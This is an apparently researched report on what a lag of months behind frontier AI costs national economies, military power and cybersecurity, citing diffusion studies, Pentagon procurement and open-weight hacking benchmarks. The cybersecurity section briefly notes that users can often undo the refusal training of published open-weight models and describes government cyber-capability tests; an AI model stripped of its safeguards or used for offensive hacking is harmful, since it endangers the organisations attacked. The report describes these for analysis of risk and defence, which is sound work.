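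So far, the leaders' sales have held up against cheaper rivals. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, early in the third quarter, yet Anthropic's revenue that quarter still rose by $5.4 billion from the previous one. Anthropic was also buying extra compute at high prices, which it would have had little reason to do if it were losing customers to cheaper rivals. Mowshowitz's explanations for Anthropic's slower growth include a strong closed rival and complaints about Anthropic's own models, but not competition from cheap open models.

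Strong sales in 2026 don't guarantee high prices later, yet Anthropic has already committed to large future spending. In its November filing, it reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. That yearly average exceeds its revenue run rate in October, so Anthropic needs revenue to keep growing even if competition from open models lowers its price per task.

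## What does a lag of months cost a national economy?

If AI adds 1% a year to output, a country that gets every AI model four months late is about 0.33% poorer than it would otherwise be, while one that gets the models on time but uses them half as much is about 5% poorer after ten years. History also suggests that how much a country uses a technology matters more than exactly when it arrives. Losing access altogether would cost far more than a four-month delay.

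### Arriving late and using less

Suppose AI adds 1% a year to output, on top of whatever growth the country would have had anyway. After t years, output is e^(0.01t) times what it would have been without AI. A country that follows the same path L years late is at e^(0.01(t − L)), so its shortfall is

1 − e^(−0.01L)

Four months is a third of a year, so the country is 0.33% poorer. The gap does not depend on the time t, so it is the same in year twenty as in year two.

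Now suppose a country gets every model on the first day but uses AI only a fraction u as intensively. AI then adds u% a year, and the shortfall after t years is

1 − e^(−0.01(1 − u)t)

This one keeps growing.

| Years since the start | Four months late | Twelve months late | On time, half the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.33% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
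| 20 | 0.33% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

For a national economy, using AI half as much as the leader becomes more harmful than a four-month delay after eight months. Over ten years, the four-month delay does as much harm as using AI 3.3% less than the leader.

A four-month delay still costs about 0.33% of output every year, or $67 billion in an economy of $20 trillion, roughly the size of the European Union's. Over ten years, the delay costs a total of about 3.3% of one year's output, while half use costs about 25%.

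These results depend on some strong assumptions:

- **AI adds 1% a year.** This is a round number, not a forecast. At 3% a year, the four-month delay costs 1% and half use costs 14% after ten years.
- **The contribution is steady.** If AI's contribution to growth speeds up, the same delay costs more.
- **Half the use brings half the benefit.** Firms probably start with the most valuable uses, so a country that uses AI half as much may lose less than half of the gain.
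- **The economy feels the whole delay.** If firms need years to reorganise around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, many wouldn't have used the newest model in its first four months anyway. The true cost of the delay would then be below 0.33%.

### Two centuries of late arrivals

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. A four-month lag behind the AI frontier is less than 1% as long.

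Comin and Hobijn inferred each country's adoption date from the shape of its usage curve. Use of a technology rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started recently. In the 2008 draft of their paper, for example, the method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method gave plausible and precise dates for only 836 of the draft's 1,278 combinations of country and technology.

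The draft also converts years of delay into lost income. If a country adopts everything D years later than the United States, its income is lower by about

0.014 / (1 − 0.3) × D = 2% × D

Here 0.014 is the yearly growth of American productivity and 0.3 is capital's share of income. Dividing 0.014 by 0.7, which is one minus capital's share, accounts for the extra capital that a more productive economy builds up and gives growth of 2% a year. Being four months late with every technology would therefore cost 0.67% of income. If AI provided half of that growth, being four months late with AI alone would cost 0.33%, as in the calculation above.

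Comin and Hobijn concluded that differences in adoption dates account for at least a quarter of the income differences between countries. But the gaps in adoption were often decades long. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did. They adopted newer ones about as fast as rich countries did, during decades when their economies grew by around 6% a year. Faster adoption may have made them richer, but growing richer also makes it easier to adopt new technology, and the study can't fully separate the two effects.

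### Why the date stopped mattering so much

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it. Their data covered 25 technologies in 139 countries, with measures such as the number of computers or the tonnes of steel made in electric furnaces. On a graph of use over time, a later arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down. They adjusted for income because richer countries buy more of everything.

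The average adoption lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used technologies 47% as intensively as Western countries did. Mechanical spindles, invented in 1779, took an average of 130 years to reach the countries in the sample, while the internet took six. Poorer countries shortened their delays faster than rich ones did, but they fell further behind in how intensively they used newer technologies.

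Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a model of economic growth and simulated the years from 1820 to 2000 to see which gap mattered more for income. Over that period, the ratio of average income in Western countries to that in non-Western countries grew almost fourfold.

| Scenario | Growth in the income ratio, 1820 to 2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual history | 3.9-fold |
| Simulation with both trends | 2.95-fold |
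| Delays shrink, intensity gap stays at its early level | almost none |
| Intensity gap widens, delays stay at their early level | 3.5-fold |

Delays in adopting new technologies explain about half of the divergence between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, poorer countries got new technologies sooner and sooner but still fell behind because they used them less.

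This supports the ranking in the first table, but not its exact numbers. Comin and Mestieri measured intensity as what remained after accounting for dates, income and general trends. They didn't try to explain why it differed, and bad roads, scarce credit and taxes could all contribute. They also compared rich countries with poor ones, so their results give no reason to expect Germany to use AI only 47% as intensively as the United States.

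AI could also spread more evenly than older technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies. The intensity gap persisted for most of them. For the internet, developing countries were still at only 44% of the advanced level. They were 35% ahead of advanced countries on 4G mobile networks, but the 4G data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The number of people who can reach a free chatbot is an equally poor guide to how much they use it.

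### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist whom Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, compared countries that were much closer to each other in wealth and technology. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues against the theory of leading sectors. *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund (Wellisz 2024), explains that under this theory a country rises by dominating a few new industries, while Ding argues that broad adoption across many sectors drives long-run growth.

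Ding's theory applies to general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in most of the economy but take decades to raise productivity. Ding thinks some countries spread these technologies more widely mainly because they train more ordinary engineers who can apply them. British mechanics' institutes trained such engineers through evening lectures in the first industrial revolution, and American universities did so for computers through computer science degrees.

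Japan is the most useful case for AI because it seemed to be winning against the United States. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, summarises what happened. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and leading-sector theory predicted that Japan would overtake the United States. Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s. But computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, including its services. The United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s, and Japan fell further behind.

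One of the reviewers, David Kang, doubts that computers were the main reason. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed much higher output per person to match the American economy. Japan then grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019, which Kang attributes to its unwillingness to reform. Ding replied that Japan was a real challenger because its total output had reached 71% of America's. Kang's point about reform is harder to dismiss, because a country that stagnates for other reasons will probably also be slow to adopt computers.

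Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, want a clearer account of which training systems work, so that researchers can identify effective ones in advance rather than infer them from a country's later success. Daniel Drezner adds that nobody can reliably tell beforehand which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose.

Ding's theory rests on too few great-power transitions to estimate what a lag costs. But if general-purpose technologies take decades to pay off, a four-month head start is unlikely to decide which country benefits most.

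### Which countries use AI most?

Ding thought the United States was better placed than China to spread AI because it has more software engineers throughout its economy and its firms adopt new software more readily. Current data only partly support this. The Microsoft report that put the United Arab Emirates at 64% estimates that 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which ranked the United States 24th in the world. The table uses Microsoft's figures to compare use in the seven model-building countries with how far their best models were behind the frontier at the time.

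| Country | Lag of its best model | People using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | none | 28% |
| China | 5.3 months | 16% |
| South Korea | 5.9 months | 31% |
| France | 7.0 months | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 months | 39% |
| Canada | 7.8 months | 35% |
| Israel | 11.6 months | 36% |

The two countries with the best models had the lowest rates of use, though building models presumably doesn't discourage people from using them.

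Microsoft's figure for China is doubtful because Microsoft starts from data on its own products and adjusts for differences between countries, which is difficult where people mostly use local services. The China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 37% of the population, which would put China ahead of the United States.

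The ranking is different for AI use by firms. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share ranged from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025. But that survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees, and large firms are more likely to use AI, so the United States would probably be ahead in a comparison of similar firms.

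These figures don't measure intensity in Comin and Mestieri's sense, because someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. If the share of users did measure intensity, Americans would use AI 64% as intensively as the French, and the United States would lose 3.5% of output over ten years by not matching France. Even a third of that difference would cost the country more than a four-month delay in models.

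### The proposal for a European second mover

If using AI matters more than inventing it, Europe might do well to stop trying to build the best models, as the economist Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo proposed in *The smart second mover* in July 2025. They argued that Europe was unlikely to catch up with the United States and China, partly because energy there costs two to three times as much as in America and new buildings are slow to win approval. But Europe has a large market, educated workers and strong manufacturers of machines, cars and medicines. If models become interchangeable, most of the profit should go to the firms that use them best.

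Their plan aims for fast adoption and competition between suppliers. To speed up adoption, the EU would drop some of the AI Act's rules for manufacturing and health care, subsidise firms that build AI into their production, and pool industrial and medical data for training. To keep suppliers competing, it would require them to offer standard interfaces, so that customers could switch without rebuilding their software. The EU did something similar when it made banks open their systems to new payment companies.

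In a sequel, *The Smart Second Mover, Part II*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo called this plan incomplete. They had assumed that, once the rules allowed it, European companies would emerge to turn general models into tools for a hospital or a tax office. They now wanted governments to create demand by buying such tools, and to let foreign technology companies pay part of a new digital tax by investing in joint ventures with European partners.

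Garicano and Saa-Requejo's 2026 update, *Three theses on AI value capture*, argues that replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one adds little in most organisations. For example, a tax authority could already use an older model to find suspicious returns, but it is slowed down by having to justify every decision against a taxpayer in law and defend it on appeal. They also cite the $27 billion that the American government gave hospitals, starting in 2009, to digitise their records. More than a decade later, doctors spend about half their day filling in those records.

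In the simple calculation, a six-month lag costs 0.5% of output. These examples suggest the true figure is lower outside a few fields such as programming. The Brussels think tank Bruegel similarly argues that Europe can gain more by adopting AI than by developing it.

### Does the second-best model earn anything?

In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, from the same newsletter, Pieter Garicano and Grimm (2026) dispute the idea that an older model is nearly as good. They conclude that "the second mover earns nothing", arguing, like Pilz and colleagues, that a tiny improvement can be worth a great deal where people compete.

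Lagging a few months behind the frontier is a serious problem for a company that sells models, but a smaller one for a country that uses them. If two German law firms both have an older model, neither gains an advantage over the other, and Germany loses little. It loses more when a German exporter competes with an American one that has the newest model. Losses in industries that compete internationally could therefore be much larger than the average of 0.33%.

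Pieter Garicano and Grimm want Europe to buy the best American models, and they don't want it to build its own frontier model either. A country that buys the best models has no lag in the models it uses, so the cost of being a second mover must have another source.

### Profits, taxes and skills

One such cost is that part of the gain goes abroad, along with the tax on it. Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo warn that European industry could end up like the hotel trade, which pays booking platforms up to 30% of the price of a room. If AI added 1% a year to a country's output and foreign suppliers took 30% of that, the country would keep 0.7% a year, and after ten years it would be 3% poorer than if it had kept everything. That loss is nine times the cost of a four-month delay, and the country would bear it even if it got every model on the day of release.

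The payments are much smaller today. Anthropic's annualized worldwide revenue was about $81 billion in October 2026. If a quarter of that came from the EU, those payments would equal about 0.1% of the EU's output. The company made an operating loss in the third quarter, so there was little profit to tax. Competition from cheap open models should limit what suppliers can charge later, but if one supplier came to dominate, Europe could pay closer to the hotels' 30%.

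A country without frontier developers may also miss out on skills. People who build the best models learn things that users don't, and they may go on to found the next generation of companies. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by AI researchers, argues that Europe risks economic and political irrelevance unless it competes at the frontier (reported in Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*).

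China's car industry provides some evidence that a follower country can learn by working with leading foreign firms, even if their local partners don't. From 1994, foreign carmakers that wanted to build cars in China needed a Chinese partner. According to Saa-Requejo and Luis Garicano, the state-owned partners collected the profits but never learned to design competitive cars. Yet workers who changed jobs took their knowledge to other Chinese firms, which could also buy the same high-quality parts as the joint ventures. Domestic models had 65% more faults than joint-venture models in 2001, but only 33% more by 2014. Independent companies such as BYD later benefited from the same suppliers when building electric cars.

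A follower can learn a lot without leading, but China took about two decades to do it, and the benefits went to different companies from the ones the government had chosen. Ding's cases also suggest that many competent engineers matter more than a few brilliant inventors. But even a small loss of skills would be expensive if it lasted. There is no good estimate of how much doing no frontier work would reduce a country's growth, but if it were 0.1 percentage points a year, the country would be 1% poorer after ten years than it would otherwise have been, which is three times the cost of the delay.

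### If a supplier withdraws access

All these figures assume the country can keep using foreign models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models. The company couldn't separate foreign nationals from Americans, so it blocked public access worldwide, according to *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards.

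The cut-off did little damage to any economy, because it lasted 18 days and covered only two models. Users could go back to slightly older models, so the effect was like that of a short lag. Losing all AI would cost far more. If AI adds 1% a year to output for five years, output ends up about 5% higher than it would be without AI, and a country that then lost all its AI could lose most of that gain. The full 5% is 15 times the cost of being four months behind for a year, which is about 0.33% of that year's output. Even 18 days without any AI would cost up to 0.25%.

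Open-weight models limit the loss because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 five to six months behind the models that Anthropic had to block. A country that could switch to it overnight would lose only about 0.5% of output. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) calls the tendency of open models to catch up within months the great equaliser for countries other than the United States and China, though perhaps a temporary one.

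Switching to an open model would take time and require chips. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the EU gets 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc and the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. If the United States withdrew cloud services as well as models, many European firms would have nowhere to run an open model.

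Europe could protect itself against losing access to American models by making its firms use European ones now. If those models are still seven or eight months behind, this would cost about 0.6% of output every year. Suppose a cut-off would last a year and cost 5% of output. The policy would then pay for itself only if the chance of a cut-off was above about one in eight each year. Pieter Garicano and Grimm add that being a large customer makes a cut-off less likely, because American companies would lobby against losing the business.

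A backup that firms use only in an emergency would be much cheaper, since they could keep using the best models until then. In their 2026 update, Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose that a coalition of middle powers pay for a shared open model, one or two steps behind the frontier. A reader objected that if models are becoming cheap commodities, Europe has no reason to pay for another one. Chinese developers already provide a free backup, so a European one would be worth its cost mainly if they stopped publishing their weights. Europe's record with such projects is also poor. In 2005, France and Germany set out to build a rival to Google. They soon disagreed and split the project in two, and both halves had closed by 2013.

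## What does a lag of months cost in military power?

A three-month lag in AI models probably reduces an army's power only slightly most of the time, because armies usually take longer than that to put a new model to use. The lag could matter in a short war whose outcome depended on something only the newest model can do, but there is no public evidence of such a case.

### From a new model to a military effect

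American forces can't run software on their networks until an official grants it an authority to operate, a formal decision that its security risks are acceptable. A first authorisation can cost more than $1.5 million, according to the trade magazine FedTech (2025). MeriTalk reports that the Agriculture Department has approved some systems in two months, far below the federal average. The military has found it harder to speed up. CSET's *Outpaced*, a Georgetown University study, finds that more than a decade of reform has barely changed the first half of the military process, which takes the most time.

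Top-secret networks have no connection to the internet, so someone has to install and maintain a separate copy of the model inside them. Microsoft, for example, took a year and a half to offer GPT-4 on its top-secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

Troops in the field also need hardware that works when the enemy cuts the network. The Cipher Brief notes that OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows access only through the cloud, so nobody can build its models into weapons or sensors. In March 2026 the Army announced a project to develop AI that works without good communications, but it is still at an early stage. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that fit on one consumer graphics card are up to a year behind the frontier. Many of the best small models are open-weight, so rival armies can start from the same ones. A three-month gap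 between two countries' largest models is therefore weak evidence of how the AI in their drones compares.

The model then needs military data and a connection to much older command systems. Aaron Estes, a former defence official, told The Cipher Brief that most programmes get stuck here, between a prototype and a system troops trust. Finally, soldiers have to learn when to rely on the model, and commanders have to revise doctrine, the official principles for how a force fights.

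| Step | Known duration | Multiple of a 93-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| First security authorisation (FedTech) | 6 months to 3 years | 2 to 12 |
| Average federal authorisation (MeriTalk) | 210 days | 2.3 |
| GPT-4's move to a top-secret cloud (Forecast International) | 18 months | 6 |
| Frontier performance on one graphics card (Epoch AI) | up to 12 months | 4 |
| Turning AI into a battlefield advantage (The Cipher Brief) | "years" | unknown |

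Some of these steps can overlap, so the durations don't simply add up. But they show how easily a follower could make up for a late start. If the follower gets a model L days after the leader, and the two armies take A_follower and A_leader days to field it, the follower's troops receive it

L + A_follower − A_leader

days after the leader's troops. With a lag of 93 days, a leader that needs 210 days and a follower that needs 60, the result is −57. The follower's troops would have the capability almost two months *before* the leader's.

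### Horowitz's theory of military innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the countries that gain from a new way of fighting are those that can pay for it and reorganise their armed forces to use it. The expense depends on how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Armed forces find it easier to change if they experiment a lot, define their main task broadly and haven't built up decades of bureaucracy around the old methods.

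An innovation that requires little money and little reorganisation spreads quickly, so the first country to use it gains only a short advantage. If it is expensive and requires a major reorganisation, few countries can adopt it, and those that do may keep their advantage for a long time.

The aircraft carrier is one of his main cases. Britain commissioned HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, about four years before the United States and Japan had carriers. But the Royal Navy saw aircraft mainly as scouts and support for its battleships, and until the late 1930s the separate Royal Air Force controlled much of naval aviation. The American and Japanese navies did more to develop the carrier as a striking force, and in December 1941 Japan sent six carriers together against Pearl Harbor. Britain had carriers first and had the money to build more, but it lost its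 lead of several years because it was slower to reorganise.

On this theory, a lead of months in language models should be worth little by itself. Civilian customers pay for most of the development, and any army can buy or download a model that is nearly as good, so adopting one takes little money but a lot of organisational change. However, the theory is based mostly on weapons that took years to build, and an army can deploy software across a large force much faster than it can build a carrier fleet.

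### The Pentagon's 30-day target

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth signed a strategy meant to remove many of these delays. In it, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, says it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". Its AI office must set up a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The department will make the ability to do this a primary criterion for buying models. The 30-day target is for delivery, so some units may still not be using a new model by then.

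The strategy also covers later steps. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. An office that refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Each service must appoint someone to jointly develop AI tools and ways of fighting, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

ChatGPT went live on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools, on 31 August 2026, 203 days after OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In June, the company expected to launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes months of the 203 days to security testing. The portal handles only unclassified work at this security level.

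That is nearly seven times the 30-day target and more than twice the 93-day lag of the best open model. But this was a supplier's first product on the portal, and updates to an approved product should be faster. No good public figure shows how old the models on the Pentagon's networks usually are.

Adopting AI quickly also has risks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* warns that wider data sharing gives spies more to attack, and that the 30-day rule could deepen dependence on a few suppliers. There may also be too few people to catch mistakes. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. An army that fields a faulty model early could easily do worse than one that waits three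 months for a tested model.

### How American forces use language models

Much of the documented use is staff work. ChatGPT on GenAI.mil supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, mostly by working with documents (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal is meant to serve more than three million people and had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

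Language models also run inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software that combines battlefield data and supports decisions, including the choice of targets. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. American intelligence agencies said in March 2026 that AI had influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts. These sources don't show how much a newer model improved the result of an operation.

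The clearest comparison comes from an anonymous American official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The official pays for Claude at home and can do there in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil didn't let the official build agents or connect the model to an email inbox.

The twelvefold difference is one official's estimate, but it is much larger than the effect of using a slightly older model. In Merali's experiment with ordinary chatbots, a model four months newer saved professionals less than 3% of their time. If the estimate is even roughly right, the Pentagon would gain far more from letting people use its current models properly than from getting the next model three months earlier.

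### What is known about the Chinese military

Chinese forces can download the leading Chinese models and run them on their own machines, without a network connection or the developer's permission. This could remove some of the delays that closed models cause. American defence agencies have fewer choices, because Congress has banned them from using DeepSeek, and the best American open-weight model is further behind the frontier.

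Some evidence suggests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is using this freedom. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that found DeepSeek in the PLA's efforts to modernise military health care. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. The tenders show only what the PLA wants to buy, and the laboratory result doesn't show that any unit can do the same in the field.

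The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks China's real strength is moving civilian technology into military use. It cites a Georgetown study of 2,857 contract notices for military AI from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defence research institutes dominated the contracts, but many less traditional suppliers also won work. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, likewise argues that ideas now spread within months and that the side that fields them fastest will have the advantage.

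Both accounts describe how the Chinese system should work. Neither measures how many days the PLA takes to get a new model into use, so it isn't clear that China is faster. The American strategy also describes US operational data from two decades of combat as an advantage that China would find hard to copy.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A country can have the world's best AI developer and still lose access to that developer's models. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and it won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, but the January strategy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use".

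Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

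The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has since asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

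The military took about seven months to replace Claude. On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day deadline, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

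Both men had reasons to say the change went well. Michael was defending his department's decision, and Palantir sells Maven. But the loss was plausibly small, because OpenAI, Google and xAI also make strong models. A country with only one good developer would have had to choose between accepting that developer's terms and using an inferior model. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, since the leading company can change from month to month.

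### Could a few months decide a war?

Better models could help a commander plan faster than the enemy can react. The January strategy calls for updates to arrive faster than an opponent can adapt to them. But armies also have to move people, fuel and ammunition. Suppose that planning an attack takes 24 hours and moving the troops takes 72. If AI cuts the planning to six hours, the operation takes 78 hours instead of 96. If a newer model cuts the planning to five hours, the army saves one more hour, or 1.3% of the total. An hour would matter far more when an army is hunting a missile launcher that is about to move, because analysis then takes up most of the available time.

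Intelligence work is a better reason to want the newest model. A model that connects two facts in a million pages of intercepted messages may reveal an attack that an older model would miss. DeepSeek V4 Pro did less than half as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro at finding several facts in a very long text, so the loss from lagging could be large. But analysts can't use the better model until it reaches their classified network, and it can find only what their agencies have collected. An enemy could also fool the newest model by planting false documents. Estes warns that military AI has to cope with incomplete data and deliberate deception, which consumer products are not designed for.

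A follower has time to catch up during a long war, but in a three-week war it has to fight with whatever it has on the first day. Suppose that a new AI capability important enough to change a battle appears once every two years, and that both armies take equally long to field it. With a three-month lag, the follower lacks the newest such capability for three months out of every 24, or 12.5% of the time. With a one-year lag, it lacks that capability half the time.

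An attacker could wait for one of these periods, so 12.5% understates the danger. But the attacker would have to finish training with the new capability, know that the opponent still lacked it, and have ships, missiles and troops ready within the same three months. It would also have to trust an untested system with the outcome of a war. This is possible for a cyberattack, which needs little physical preparation, but much harder for an invasion.

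A lead might also deter an opponent who never sees it used. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could have productive talks with China about AI "because we are in the lead". But a lead deters only if the other side believes in it. Testers put DeepSeek V4 anywhere from two to eight months behind, and neither government knows exactly what the other has in secret. Chinese leaders deciding whether to attack Taiwan would probably give more weight to things they can count, such as ships and missiles.

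### Is military AI a race?

The best case for competing hard comes from *AI Race*, an essay by Prasad and Welch published in about 2023 in *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter on China and technology. The essay distinguishes definite races from indefinite ones. A marathon is definite because it has a finish line, and only the final order counts. Military AI is an indefinite race, in which either side can regain the lead but being behind at any moment is dangerous.

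Prasad and Welch's example is the naval competition before the First World War. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain introduced in 1906, made older battleships look obsolete, and Germany rushed to build its own dreadnoughts. Neither country gained a permanent advantage, but each feared what the other might do while ahead. Prasad and Welch think a temporary Chinese lead in AI could similarly tempt Xi Jinping to attack Taiwan, especially if he expected the lead not to last. They call this "now or never" feeling temporal claustrophobia. They also argue that AI would strengthen the civilian economy, and it was economic strength that allowed the Allies to outproduce the Axis in the Second World War.

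Arbel and Tokson, writing on the legal site Lawfare, agree that there is no finish line, but they draw the opposite conclusion because they think rushing makes both sides less safe. If each country sees the other's investment as preparation for an attack, both will invest more, and talk of a race helps to create one. A country that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon might strike first. Arbel and Tokson doubt that advanced AI could disable China's nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to networks. They also expect commanders in a race to hand too many decisions to AI because it is faster than people.

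Some military leads last. The United States has kept its advantage in stealth aircraft for decades, but that advantage depends on factories and manufacturing skills that a rival can't download. AI ideas leak much more easily, and a serious race would bring more espionage against private data centres. A lead of a few months in models is therefore a poor basis for long-term military superiority.

It doesn't fully answer Prasad and Welch, who need only a short period of danger for their argument to work. The history they cite is a better answer. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected their position to get worse. A Chinese government that saw the American lead growing might feel the same pressure to act early, so a larger lead could raise the risk of war as well as lower it. Germany took about three years to commission an equivalent of Britain's Dreadnought,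 far longer than today's lag in AI, yet Britain didn't use that time to attack.

The article's editor adds that the navies also misjudged which ships would matter. They underinvested in submarines before the First World War, and many were shocked during the Second by how much more useful carriers were than battleships.

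## What does a lag cost in cybersecurity?

A lag hurts the follower in most fields, but in cybersecurity the followers include criminals who use open-weight models, so a longer lag protects the people they might attack. Open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by about four to seven months. Most of the harm from such a short lag falls on organisations that are slow to repair their software.

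### Why a few months can matter

An attacker with a better hacking model might damage a defender with an older one, because the better model can find flaws that the older one missed. A firm with a better office assistant doesn't harm its rivals this way. Armies also face an opponent, but they need months to approve a new model and connect it to their command systems, while a criminal can download an open model, or rent one from a host, and start using it at once.

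Defenders work on a timescale of days to months. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention for publishing a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could use. Whoever finds it waits 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch (the repair) comes out, if that is sooner, so that users have time to install the patch. A three-month lag therefore lasts about as long as a repair cycle.

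The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers, block dangerous requests and ban people. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, and users can then often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

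### How far behind are open models at hacking?

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security. It also tested how far they could get through longer attacks on simulated networks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) used a cybersecurity-only version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a fourth estimate, from Lyptus Research.

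| Source | Open model | Closed models it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | not given | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
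| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | not given | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure uses a different starting point, so it doesn't show that the lag grew. AISI counted from one model's release to the other's, while Lee and Barry counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 came out. At release, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out in March and April. The lag therefore seems to have shrunk since 2025, but there is no good evidence that it changed between June and October.

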